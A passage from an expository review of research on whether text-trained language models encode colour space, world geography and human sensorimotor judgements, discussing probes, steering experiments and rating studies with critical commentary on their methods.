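Warm colours such as yellow, orange and red matched human colour space better than cool ones such as blue and green. Abdou and colleagues connect this to a 2017 finding by the cognitive scientist Edward Gibson and others that, across languages, people communicate warm colours more efficiently than cool ones. Gibson's explanation is that the objects people care about tend to be warm-coloured, while cool colours are more often in the background. Abdou and colleagues suggest that this bias carries over into text.

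To test the connection, they computed each chip's surprisal, which measures how hard it is for a listener to work out which chip a speaker means:

S(c) = Σ P(w | c) · log(1 / P(c | w))

The sum runs over the names w that people use for chip c. If everyone calls a chip "green" and the name applies equally to 60 chips, the chip's surprisal is log₂ 60, or 5.9 bits. If the name applies equally to only 10 chips, the surprisal is 3.3 bits. The probe did slightly worse on chips with high surprisal, with correlations between 0.12 and 0.17.

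The difference in the probe results has a simpler explanation that involves no bias in text. The probe's only information about a chip is its names, so it cannot distinguish two chips that everyone calls "green", and "green" and "blue" cover large parts of the chart. This doesn't explain the difference in the RSA, which uses each word once, but the pattern there is less consistent, because violet and purple were among the best-matched words.

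Abdou and colleagues also tried to predict each word's τ from how people use it in web text. Words that modify many different nouns matched colour space better, as did words that appear more often directly before or attached to a noun, as in "a red skirt". They also report that words that often appear in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched worse. This makes sense because such phrases contain little information about hue, but the direction of the effect is uncertain. They measured fixed phrases by an entropy that is low for words that regularly occur with only a few others, and they interpret a negative coefficient as showing that fixed phrases hurt. With the measure as described, a negative coefficient would mean that words in fixed phrases matched better.

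Words that appear in more sentences stating a colour outright, such as "the banana is yellow", did not match measurably better. They should have if colour structure came mostly from such sentences, but with only 18 words, the regression could easily have missed an effect.

In a preliminary test, the match was no better in VisualBERT and VideoBERT, two models trained on images or video as well as text. This may mean that text had already supplied what the measures could detect, or that these early models did not link colour words to pixels well.

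### Unusual colour names

People often give colours more inventive names than "maroon". *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idobro, 2023) used 953,522 colours and their names from ColorNames, a website where anyone can name a colour. It scored the names for concreteness, from 1 to 5, and subjectivity, from 0 to 1. "Red pine brown" scores 4.3 for concreteness and "mysterious skyscape" 1.9, while "mathematically perfect purple" scores 1 for subjectivity.

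They tested BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and FastText with the two earlier measures and a third based on a method called optimal transport. The third measure matches names to colours using only the similarities among the names and among the colours, without being given any correct pairs. It therefore tests whether those similarities are enough to link each name to its colour. The match was generally low and fell as the names became more subjective. FastText again did well against the other models.

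Loyola and colleagues take this as a sign that subjective language may require grounding, but showing that would take a comparison with people. Someone with perfect colour vision who reads "mysterious skyscape" also has little idea which of many blues, purples and greys the name's inventor had in mind, and no model could predict a colour that the name does not determine.

One of their less prominent results is more favourable to text. With BERT, the linear mapping scored 0.40 on names containing a colour word and 0.38 on names without one, so BERT must have learned something about the colours of the things that the second group of names mention. Both scores are far below the 2021 selectivity, but the test was harder, because most names were new combinations of words rather than averages of the same 18 vectors.

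In a second experiment, the models filled in a missing comparison. Given "rotten meat red" and "ripe red pepper", for example, the right answer is "darker". The prompt included several solved examples, and the models chose among 81 comparatives. They often ranked the correct one first, and they did about equally well however subjective the colour names were. Loyola and colleagues suggest that the models have learned relations among colours without anchoring them, meaning that they can't translate these relations into positions in colour space. But a model that favoured common answers like "darker" would do equally well at every level of subjectivity, so the experiment is only weak evidence for this.

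### Larger models, layer by layer

The same group later tested five newer text-only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026, *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*). They fed in thousands of colour descriptions and averaged the activations over each description's tokens. Like RSA, their measure, centred kernel alignment, compares two tables of similarities. It runs from 0 for unrelated tables to 1 for tables that are identical up to scale.

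On samples of 122 English descriptions, the best layers scored only 0.20 to 0.26 and the final layers 0.08 to 0.17. Descriptions with a basic colour term, such as "bright red", reached 0.31 to 0.41, while those without one, such as "dull teal", reached at most 0.10.

For the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, the best layer in these samples was layer 0, the embeddings, where "dark green" is represented by the average of its tokens' fixed vectors. This fits FastText's good results in the earlier experiments. Much of the similarity between colours is already in the vectors of single words, and later layers mix in information about grammar, phrasing and what comes next.

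Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn a geometry of colour language rather than of colour perception. Their evidence is that the similarity tables for different languages agree with each other better than they agree with CIELAB. In the early layers, agreement between languages averaged about 0.6 to 0.7. But translations of the same description share much besides hue, so this comparison does not show that the hue structure is weak.

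A few directions in a vector can also carry a clear signal even when the vector as a whole scores low. A linear classifier trained to separate warm colours from cool ones reached 96.7 per cent accuracy at layer 6 of Mistral-7B, against 50 per cent for guessing. A classifier can do this by learning which words belong to each group, even if the model does not arrange colours in a wheel. Still, the information is there in a form that later layers could use.

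Loyola and colleagues also claim that layers whose geometry is closer to CIELAB do better at colour tasks. Their main example is a correlation of 0.70 in Llama-3.1-8B. Only 12.5 per cent of the 120 correlations they computed were significant, and about 5 per cent would be expected by chance. They also measured task performance with probes they had trained, so the results do not show what the models themselves do with the colour information.

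### Hue rings and whether models use them

Colour structure is clearer in a few directions than in the whole vector. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) put English colour names into a short sentence and collected their vectors from an OpenAI text-embedding model. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. In the first three directions, the names formed a rough loop in the order of the colour wheel, from red through purple, blue, green, yellow and orange back to red.

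Modell and colleagues had first removed dull and very bright colours, names that did not obviously refer to colours, and some outliers. Removing the dull colours helps to make a ring, because greys and browns would otherwise fill the middle. The more impressive finding is that the remaining hues are in the right order, which removing dull colours does not explain. Distances around the loop matched distances around the colour wheel only loosely, and Modell and colleagues call an exact match "weakly plausible".

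Uneven spacing also occurs in models that accept images, so it does not necessarily show that a model was trained without them. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a ring of hues in such models, in which the hues that English speakers call green are bunched together. Language categories apparently shape the ring even when pixels are available.

The strongest evidence that a text-only model uses such a structure comes from Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B about 900 prompts of the form "The hex code … is for the color", each with a different code. At layer 19 of 32, the activations for the last word of each prompt lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it in a circle and lightness as a second dimension.

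They then sorted the activations into groups by hue, found the centre of each group and marked evenly spaced points between neighbouring centres. While the model processed one fixed prompt, they shifted its layer-19 activation towards each point in turn and recorded the probabilities of seven words, from "red" to "purple". The probabilities changed smoothly and predictably along the path. This intervention goes further than a probe because changing the internal colour changed the word the model was about to produce.

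The prompts contained hex codes, so the surface may partly reflect arithmetic on amounts of red, green and blue rather than what the model learned from ordinary talk about colour. Also, an activation typical of prompts whose answer is "green" would probably make "green" more likely even if the groups formed no ring. The informative results are those between the centres, which Bhalla and colleagues show as probability curves without comparing the path around the ring with a shortcut across it.

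Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for days of the week in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, using the same Llama model. They asked it questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven answers, and moved the activation from one day to another in 50 steps. Along the curve, the model's answer passed through the days in order. Along a straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes an unrelated word became more likely than any day. Months, letters and ages gave similar results.

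Wurgaft and colleagues did not test colours, for which the shortcut would be especially interesting. A straight line from red to cyan in colour space passes through grey, whereas the ring of weekdays has no day in its middle. If a model's answers went from "red" to "gray" to "cyan" along the straight line, and through the other hues in order around the ring, the middle of its internal colour space would be meaningful as well as the rim.

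## Maps of the world inside language models

An American newspaper article that mentions Dallas is more likely to mention Houston than Boston, so a large collection of newspapers contains enough information to draw a rough map of the United States. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, recovered such a map for the 50 largest American cities. They rated the similarity of every pair of cities with latent semantic analysis. This method compresses a table of which words occur in which texts, and it can rate two cities as similar even if no article mentions both. They then used multidimensional scaling to arrange the cities on a flat sheet so that similar cities lay close together. The cities' positions correlated with their true latitudes and longitudes, and a simpler method that counted which words appear together gave the same result.

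Like the hexagon of colours, the map has no fixed orientation. Gatti et al. (2022) note in *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations* that these word statistics could not distinguish latitude from longitude, or a correct map from one with north and south reversed. The map was also rough, and Recchia (2014) takes the results to suggest that someone who relied on language statistics alone would have a fairly unreliable mental map. But the approach works even for fictional places. Louwerse and Nick Benesh found in *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012) that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth.

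Early language models did little better than word statistics at locating cities. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, put the names of 3,527 cities into short sentences such as "She moved to X" and fitted linear probes to the activations of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 to predict each city's coordinates. On held-out cities, the large version of BERT missed by an average of 3,077 km and GPT-2 by 4,498 km. Word2vec's static embeddings missed by 3,447 km, about the distance from Madrid to Moscow. When they shuffled the coordinates, the error was about 6,900 km. They concluded that the models had learned only limited geography, but that text probably contains more, because the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa did better than the smaller ones.

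### Forty thousand places in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, repeated the experiment with much larger models and ten times as many places. They collected the names and coordinates of 39,585 cities, lakes, buildings and other places whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. They fed each name to Llama-2 and recorded the activation for the name's last token at every layer. They then fitted a probe to the activations for most of the places and used it to predict the latitude and longitude of the rest.

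The largest Llama-2 model, with 70 billion parameters, has 8,192 numbers in each activation, so Gurnee and Tegmark guarded against fitting noise with ridge regression, which chooses the weights W that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Each row of A is the activation for one place, and the same row of Y is that place's true latitude and longitude. The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

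For the 70-billion-parameter model, the probe reached an R² of 0.91 on held-out places. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Prompting the model for the location made almost no difference, so it apparently retrieves the location from the name alone. More flexible, nonlinear probes did hardly any better than linear ones.

Gurnee and Tegmark also fitted separate probes for about 30,000 places in the United States and 20,000 in New York City. The R² was 0.86 for the United States but only 0.36 for New York City, where most of the places are schools, churches and bridges that few texts discuss.

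Some of the names contain clues to their location. About a quarter of the places in the world set had a state or province attached, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". The American set includes zip codes, whose first digit rises roughly from the east coast to the west, so a probe could estimate longitude fairly well from that digit alone.

### The country-label problem

A probe can score this well even if the model has no map, because the model might store only which country each place is in. Suppose an activation consists of three numbers. The first is 1 for places in Norway and 0 for all others, and the second and third work the same way for Italy and Kenya. A researcher fits a latitude probe on two cities from each country and tests it on a third city from each. The best the probe can do is predict the average latitude of the two cities it was fitted on in that country.

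| Country | Training cities | Probe's prediction | Held-out city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Oslo 59.9°, Bergen 60.4° | 60.2° | Trondheim 63.4° |
| Italy | Rome 41.9°, Milan 45.5° | 43.7° | Naples 40.9° |
| Kenya | Nairobi −1.3°, Kisumu −0.1° | −0.7° | Mombasa −4.0° |

The probe's R² on the three held-out cities is 0.99, but in the activations, Norway is no closer to Italy than to Kenya. The layout came entirely from the latitudes the researcher used to fit the probe.

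Testing the probe on countries left out of its training set shows the problem. If Finland has its own label but the training set included no Finnish cities, the probe has no weight for that label. It will place all of Finland at about 34° north, the average of the other three countries and roughly the latitude of Lebanon. If the activations contained a real map, the probe would place Finland near Norway.

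Gurnee and Tegmark ran this test by leaving out one country at a time, or one state in the American data and one borough in the New York data. They scored each place by the share of all predictions that landed closer to its true position than its own prediction did. If 7 per cent of the predictions are closer to Lima than the prediction for Lima is, Lima scores 0.07. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average. The table gives the average scores for the 70-billion-parameter model.

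| Places | Region included in training | Region held out |
|---|---|---|
| World | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| United States | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City | 0.262 | 0.433 |

Leaving a country out of the probe's training data more than doubled the error, but the result was still far better than guessing. The probe mostly placed held-out countries in the right direction from the centre of the map, though not in the right spot. In a similar test, a probe trained without one kind of place, such as natural landmarks, still located places of that kind fairly well.

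Overlapping labels can produce these results, though unrelated country labels cannot. If the activations also record that a place is Nordic, cold or European, Finland's predicted position will be near Norway and Sweden because it shares those labels. Gurnee and Tegmark accept that their test does not rule out a hierarchy of such features. The result for New York is close to guessing, so there is little sign of a street-level map.

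### How far static embeddings get

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the world probe with static embeddings in place of Llama-2's activations, keeping the same places, training and test split, and type of regression. Each name's vector was the average of its words' vectors, so "Caspian Sea" became the midpoint between "Caspian" and "sea". These averages gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, depending on the embeddings. Activations from Llama-2-7B, the smallest Llama-2 model, gave 0.88.

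Many ordinary words together indicate which part of the world a place is in. Names of places further east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred". Names of places further west are closer to "UCLA" and "Purdue", and those further south are closer to "dengue".

Averaging works badly for names made of common words. GloVe, one of the sets of embeddings, ignores capital letters, so the French city of Nice has the same vector as the adjective "nice". Barenholtz therefore also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which gives every Wikipedia article its own static vector, based on the words around links to the article and on the other articles it is linked with. This gives the city of Nice a vector separate from the adjective's. The table compares these vectors with the averages and with two language models, including Pythia-2.8B, an older open model. It covers only the 89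 per cent of places that have an article vector. Half of the predictions miss by less than the median error. The last column gives the correlation between predicted and true latitude within countries.

| Source of the vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | Within-country correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 |
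| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 |

Using the average coordinates of a place's country as the prediction, as in the toy example, gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, which is better than the probe did with Llama-2. Barenholtz also replaced each of the probe's Llama-2 predictions with its average prediction for the place's true country, which removed all information about positions within countries. R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude, so the variation in the probe's predictions within countries had added more error than it removed.

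An R² of 0.91 for the world is thus much weaker evidence of a map than it looks. Most of that score could come from information about which country a place is in, and fixed word associations already provide much of the rest. Barenholtz concludes only that accurate probes do not show that language models have internal maps, not that the models lack them.

### What is left in the model's favour

The article vectors had two advantages over Llama-2. Each vector was already tied to a specific place, whereas a language model has to infer the place from its name. The vectors were also trained on Wikipedia, the source of the list of places. Barenholtz acknowledges both advantages and treats the vectors as proof that static associations can be enough, not as a fair comparison with Llama-2.

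Even with those advantages, the article vectors had a median error more than three times Llama-2's. Pythia matched them on R² but had half their median error, so comparing the two by R² alone hides most of Pythia's advantage. R² depends on squared errors, so a few places put on the wrong continent can outweigh thousands of good predictions. Pythia's predictions were probably close most of the time and occasionally very wrong, while those from the article vectors were roughly right but imprecise across the whole map.

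Llama-2's activations also contain more detail about positions within countries than the world probe extracts. Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a linear regression could predict from a place's country, then trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe could no longer predict where in the world a place was, but the within-country correlations rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. Gurnee and Tegmark's probe for places in the United States had an R² of 0.80 on the same model. Both results could still partly reflect labels for states and provinces, especially when a place's name includes its state or province.

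Human mental maps have a similar weakness. Many people think that San Diego lies west of Reno because California lies west of Nevada, but Reno is further west. A model that orders places poorly within regions could therefore still have the kind of map that people have.

In the hardest test, Barenholtz held out a whole continent at a time. R² was below zero for every set of vectors, so always predicting the average coordinates would have done better. When the Americas were held out, Llama-2's median error in longitude was 152 degrees.

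If the activations had one straight direction for latitude and another for longitude, a probe fitted on four continents should have found them and worked on the fifth. Its failure is good evidence against such a simple coordinate system, but weaker evidence against maps in general, because the sum of waves described earlier can approximate a straight line where the probe was fitted and diverge from it elsewhere. Holding out a single country is an easier test because its neighbours remain in the training set, and Gurnee and Tegmark's probes did much better on it.

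### Larger models and uneven maps

Larger models generally have more accurate maps. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) tested models ranging from tiny versions of BERT to Llama-2 on nearly the same places, using the prompt "Where is X in the world?". Probe accuracy rose with size in several model families, and even very small models gave a recognisable world map. However, BERT-large did as well as a Pythia model three times larger.

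Larger models also have longer activations, so their probes may score higher because they have more numbers to fit. Godey and colleagues tried to rule this out by joining each activation to a copy of itself, and the scores got slightly worse. But this test couldn't detect the problem, because a copy gives a linear probe no new information. More convincingly, Barenholtz compressed Llama-2-7B's activations from 4,096 numbers to 300, the length of the static embeddings, and R² fell only from 0.88 to about 0.86.

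As models grew, the probes' errors fell on every continent, but Godey and colleagues found that the errors became more unequally distributed across countries. They measured this inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes and which is 0 when every country has the same error. The probes did worst in Oceania, South Asia and South America. Errors tended to be smaller for countries whose names appear more often in the training text, but the population of a place made no difference.

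### Does the model use its map?

Gurnee and Tegmark looked at individual neurons to find out whether Llama-2 uses the information it encodes about location. Each neuron in a layer computes one number and adds a vector, scaled by that number, to the activation. The researchers found "space neurons" whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe's. The output of such a neuron varies with a place's location, whether the place is a city, a building or a natural landmark.

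They then switched off two space neurons in Llama-2-7B, one at a time, and listed the ten places in a sample of Wikipedia where the model's next-word predictions worsened most. For one neuron, the word to be predicted was usually "Europe". In a sentence calling Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe, the probability of "Europe" fell to about a seventh of its normal value. For the other neuron, most of the ten were codes for tropical climates. These neurons clearly affect the model's predictions about geography, but "in Europe" and "tropical" are regional labels, so the results are as consistent with a list of associations as with a map.

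When Gurnee and Tegmark fixed the output of a time neuron at different values, the model changed the decade it predicted for the release of a song, a film and a book. They did not run a similar test on a space neuron to see whether the model would change where it located a place.

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) edited the representations of cities' locations inside GPT-Neo, a text-only model with 1.3 billion parameters, as it completed sentences saying which country a city is in. At the twelfth layer, they changed the city's activation in 80 small steps, each in the direction that would bring a probe's estimate closer to the true coordinates. This raised the model's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Steps in the opposite direction lowered it by about 50 points, to almost zero.

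They suggest that the difference arose because the model was already close to the best it could do. Another possibility is that pushing an activation far enough in a harmful direction damages it in general. A comparison with random changes of the same size would help decide between these explanations. Chen and colleagues made random changes in a related experiment and saw no loss of accuracy. However, their answers came from a separate classifier that they had trained to name countries from GPT-Neo's last layer.

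With that classifier, they also moved Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change the answer. This is their most map-like result, because the scores changed in the right direction. The country-label objection still applies, however. A probe fitted to coordinates may rely on features for individual countries, in which case moving Tokyo towards Buenos Aires would only weaken the Asian features and strengthen the South American ones.

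Researchers could learn more by shifting a model's representation of a Spanish city step by step towards Poland, using the same method as the weekday experiment described earlier. If the model uses a map, it should place the city in France and then in Germany along the way.

### Maps with little or no fitting

A probe trained on 30,000 places could easily memorise where countries are. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, used only two pairs of places at opposite extremes for each direction. They took the vectors that a Google text-embedding model produces for the place names, subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and added the two differences to get an axis. They then ranked other famous places by how closely their vectors pointed along it.

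The rankings matched the true order with a τ of 0.62 for latitude and 0.80 for longitude. In the toy example with unrelated country labels, an axis from Kenya to Norway would put those two countries at its ends and leave all the others tied in the middle, so the high correlations mean that the embeddings themselves contain some of the layout. That information could still come from words for climate, plants and religion that change gradually across the world. The Statue of Liberty landed far from New York, perhaps because there are many replicas or because "statue" and "liberty" are ordinary words. It is also uncertain whether Google's model was trained only on text.

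Longitude is hard to fit to a straight axis because it jumps from 180 to −180 degrees in the Pacific. Feuerstein and colleagues divided the world's major cities into three arcs, with ends at Manhattan, Budapest and Tokyo, and made a separate axis for each. The axis for the arc from Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan ordered its cities most accurately, with a τ of 0.85, and they suggest that the model may represent longitude as a loop. However, the inputs for this test included country names, as in "Manhattan, United States", which could explain much of the ordering.

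Predicting positions on a three-dimensional globe avoids the jump. *There is a globe in your LLM*, a post on the forum LessWrong, did this with a probe on Llama-3-8B and reported an average error of 535 miles (860 km), measured in a straight line through the Earth. Its author had first removed about 7,000 of the 40,000 places because the model gave the wrong country for them. This makes the error look smaller and excludes exactly the places for which country labels would have failed.

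*How Does a Blind Model See the Earth?* (2025) sampled points evenly across the globe, gave a model the latitude and longitude of each, and told it to answer "Land" or "Water". Colouring each point by the probability of "Land" produces a map of the world without using a probe. FlowingData remarked in *Testing views of Earth through an LLM's internals* (2025) that asking for a drawing of a world map would have given an obvious result.

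The exercise avoids the country-label problem because the prompts contain no place names and the researcher supplies no correct answers, so the model itself has to connect the numbers to the continents. In smaller models, land appeared as large smooth ellipses rather than spikes around big cities, which suggests that they had generalised from the points they knew. Much of that knowledge probably came from gazetteers rather than ordinary prose, but filling in the land between known towns is a large part of having a map.

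### Telling a map from a list of regional associations

Knowledge of which regions a place belongs to also gives information about its position. If a model has learned that a place is Nordic, on the Baltic and close to Russia, the overlap of those regions gives a rough position, and enough overlapping regions make it precise. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that models store locations in this way, as a mesh of reference points at several scales that becomes finer as models grow. It is then useful to ask how fine the mesh is, and whether it gives correct relations between places that no text has compared.

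Places whose associated words point to a different location would make a good test, as Barenholtz suggests. French Guiana borders Brazil, but it uses the euro and its official language is French. A model relying on word associations should place it closer to Europe than a model with a map would. Since models have also read that French Guiana is in South America, the test would need to check its exact position relative to nearby towns in Brazil and Suriname, not just the continent.

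An invented place would be a stricter test still, because the model could not have learned any associations with it. A prompt could say that the town of Velmora lies 100 km north of Lyon. If the model has a usable map, a probe fitted on real places should locate Velmora in eastern France, north of Lyon, and the model should answer that Dijon is closer to it than Marseille is. A model with only regional associations could identify Velmora as French but would have trouble locating it within France or comparing the distances. Passing this test would still not show that a model could plan a route through a city, which also requires knowing which streets connect.

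The largest model Barenholtz tested was Llama-2-7B, from 2023. Probes are more accurate on larger models, so a much larger text-only model might do better on unseen continents and on positions within countries.

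## Models' ratings of sensations, senses and actions compared with people's

Researchers can also give a language model, in words, a questionnaire that people have already answered, such as one asking how alike two colours look or how strongly they experience a flower by smelling it. They then correlate the model's ratings with the average human ratings. This method doesn't involve fitting a probe to the model's activations, so researchers can't introduce the structure themselves by fitting one, and they can test commercial models whose activations aren't public. The correlation ignores the overall level of the ratings, so a model that rates everything one point too high can still have a correlation of 1.

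A close match between a model's ratings and people's doesn't show how the model produced them. A model might rate "flower" high for smell because of word associations, or because its training text included a published table of such ratings.

### Six kinds of sensation

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) compared human similarity judgements with those of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In each prompt, they described the task, showed three pairs with ratings based on people's responses, and asked the model to rate a new pair from 0 to 1. They averaged ten ratings per pair. The table gives the highlighted result for each sensation.

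| Sensation | What people judged | Model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones over two octaves | GPT-4 | 0.92 |
| Loudness | 8 tones, 71.1 to 74.6 decibels | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 |
| Colour | 14 colours of the spectrum | GPT-4 | 0.89 |
| Consonants | 16 recorded speech sounds | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| Taste | 10 flavours, such as salt and quinine | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 |
| Timbre | 12 musical instruments | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |

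The ratings also matched some patterns that psychologists have found in human hearing and vision. Western listeners hear two notes an octave apart as especially alike. In GPT-3's ratings, similarity fell as tones got further apart but jumped at exactly one octave (12 semitones). Multidimensional scaling, the method that drew a map from newspaper text, arranged the tones in a spiral with one turn per octave. Marjieh and colleagues had first averaged the ratings for all pairs separated by the same interval, which made the spiral more regular but could not have created the jump at the octave. GPT-4's colour ratings produced the familiar colour wheel.

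People's agreement with each other limits how well a model can match them. Marjieh and colleagues measured this agreement for the two new datasets by comparing one half of the raters with the other, and found 0.90 for pitch and 0.46 for consonants. GPT-4 scored slightly higher than both figures, and they conclude that it performs on a par with people.

That conclusion is too generous for consonants. Both halves of a sample contain noise, so the correlation between them is lower than a perfect predictor's correlation with the ratings would be. By the standard formula, a perfect predictor would reach √0.46, or about 0.68, with ratings this reliable, and GPT-4 reached only 0.57. For pitch, the formula gives 0.95, so GPT-4's 0.92 leaves little room for improvement.

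Of these models, only GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are text-only. Marjieh and colleagues argue that GPT-4's training on images gave it no special help with colour. GPT-4 beat the average of the older models by 0.15 for colour, but also by 0.16 for pitch, 0.16 for taste and 0.14 for consonants, which pictures hardly convey. They attribute the improvement to richer training on text. However, GPT-4 had little chance to benefit from images in this experiment, because it read colour codes and never saw the colours themselves. By subtraction, the older models averaged about 0.74 for colour, which is still a strong match.

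### What the notation gives away

The people in the colour experiment judged lights of different wavelengths, whereas the models read hex codes. A hex code already contains much of the information needed to judge how similar two colours are. Simple arithmetic on the codes shows that pure red (#FF0000) is closer to a common orange (#FF8000) than to pure blue (#0000FF). A fair baseline would therefore be a formula that measures the distance between two codes without a language model.

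Sounds raise the same problem. Text can identify a tone only by a number or a note name, and both reveal octaves, because the frequency doubles and the letter repeats from one octave to the next. The tones used for loudness differed only in decibels, so a model could get most of the pattern right by subtracting one value from the other.

The correlations were highest for pitch, loudness and colour, which all have numerical scales, and lowest for instruments, flavours and consonants, which text identifies by names or letters. This difference in notation could explain much of the gap, though noise in the human data probably contributes too, at least for consonants.

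The three example ratings are a smaller concern. The 14 colours form 91 pairs and the 25 tones form 300, so a model can learn how to use the scale from three examples, but little about how the colours or tones relate to each other. The examples matter more for loudness, which has only 28 pairs.

A second experiment is better evidence that the models had learned something from how people talk. Marjieh and colleagues gave GPT-4 the hex codes of 330 colour chips and asked it to choose a name for each from a list of 15, once in English and once in Russian. Russian has separate basic words for darker blue (*siniy*) and lighter blue (*goluboy*). GPT-4 used *siniy* as the main name for 18 chips and *goluboy* for 33, compared with 29 and 26 for Russian speakers. The hex codes were the same in both languages, so arithmetic on them cannot produce this division.

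GPT-4's colour naming still didn't fully match people's. On a measure where 1 means identical groupings, GPT-4 scored 0.59 against English speakers, while two separate groups of English speakers scored about 0.74 against each other. GPT-4 also overused "turquoise", which was its main name for 46 colour chips, compared with 15 for people.

Kawakita and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Color Similarity Structures between Humans and LLMs via Unsupervised Alignment*, tested whether a model's colours can be matched to people's using only the similarities between colours. They collected similarity ratings for 93 colours and matched the colours using optimal transport, as Loyola and colleagues did in their test of colour names. GPT-4's colours closely matched those of people with typical colour vision, and GPT-3.5's matched less closely.

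This supports the earlier suggestion that colour space, unlike the hexagon of six hues, is lopsided enough to fit onto itself in only one way. But the better result comes from a model trained on images, and the notation may have helped here too, because a text prompt has to identify colours by a code or a name.

### Senses and body parts

Sensorimotor norms are people's average ratings of how strongly they experience a word's meaning through each sense and body part. The largest set, the Lancaster norms, covers about 40,000 English words, which 3,500 people rated from 0 to 5 on six senses and on actions with five parts of the body. The six senses are the usual five plus interoception, the perception of internal states such as hunger or a racing heart.

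Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, asked four models for the same ratings: GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM, which were trained on text alone, and GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, which were trained on text and images. The study used 4,442 words that also appear in the Glasgow norms, for which 829 people rated words on other features. Xu and colleagues used seven of those features, including how pleasant, exciting, large or concrete a word's meaning is, and called them non-sensorimotor, though they acknowledged that emotions also involve the body.

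When the researchers used the original Lancaster instructions, the model replied that it had no body. They therefore asked how strongly "human beings" experience a concept, instead of how strongly "you" do. The model then had to predict people's experience rather than report its own, which is easier to do from text.

The models agreed with people most on non-sensorimotor features, less on the senses and least on actions. Xu and colleagues compared each run of a model with individual people to test whether it agreed with a person less than another person would. The table counts the features for which they found no evidence of lower agreement.

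| Features | GPT-3.5 (text) | PaLM (text) | GPT-4 (text and images) | Gemini (text and images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor (7) | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Senses (6) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Actions (5) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

For every sense and every body part, both text-only models agreed with people's ratings less than people agreed with each other. The same was true of Gemini, even though it was trained on images as well as text. Xu and colleagues conclude that language alone gives a poor picture of sensation and especially of movement. The pattern remained when they controlled for how concrete the words were.

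Xu and colleagues also used RSA to compare how models' and people's ratings arranged the words, taking all the ratings in a group together, and the decline differed between the two companies' models. The OpenAI models scored only about 0.02 lower on the senses than on the non-sensorimotor features, then dropped by about 0.2 on actions. The Google models scored more than 0.2 lower on the senses than on the non-sensorimotor features, but did no worse on actions than on the senses.

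GPT-4's scores for single features don't follow the order closely either. It scored 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for hand or arm actions, both higher than its 0.64 for excitement and 0.63 for dominance (how much in control a word makes people feel). Its best scores were for features such as pleasantness and concreteness, both at 0.93.

Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak results on actions. People may seldom describe how they move, or knowledge of action may depend more on having a body. Trott and Bergen (2026), in *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, point to another possibility, that people agree less about actions in the first place. They collected ratings for 112 ambiguous words, each in four sentences, so that raters knew whether "table" meant furniture or a grid of data. One person's ratings correlated with the average of the others' at 0.64 for the senses, but only at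 about 0.5 for actions. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at between 0.45 and 0.75, and these correlations were also higher for the senses than for actions.

Disagreement among raters lowers the highest score a model can reach, so it probably explains part of the decline in the RSA. It cannot explain the counts in the table, because those already compare the models with the level of agreement between individual people.

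### Images or something else?

Xu and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of images. They first measured how closely people's ratings for each of the 18 features followed their ratings for vision. Imageability, or how easily people can picture something, had a correlation of 0.69 with vision, while taste and the torso had almost none. They then calculated how much more closely GPT-4 matched people than GPT-3.5 did on each feature. GPT-4's advantage was larger for more visual features, and this relationship explained 70 per cent of the variation. In the same comparison between Gemini and PaLM, it explained 26 per cent.

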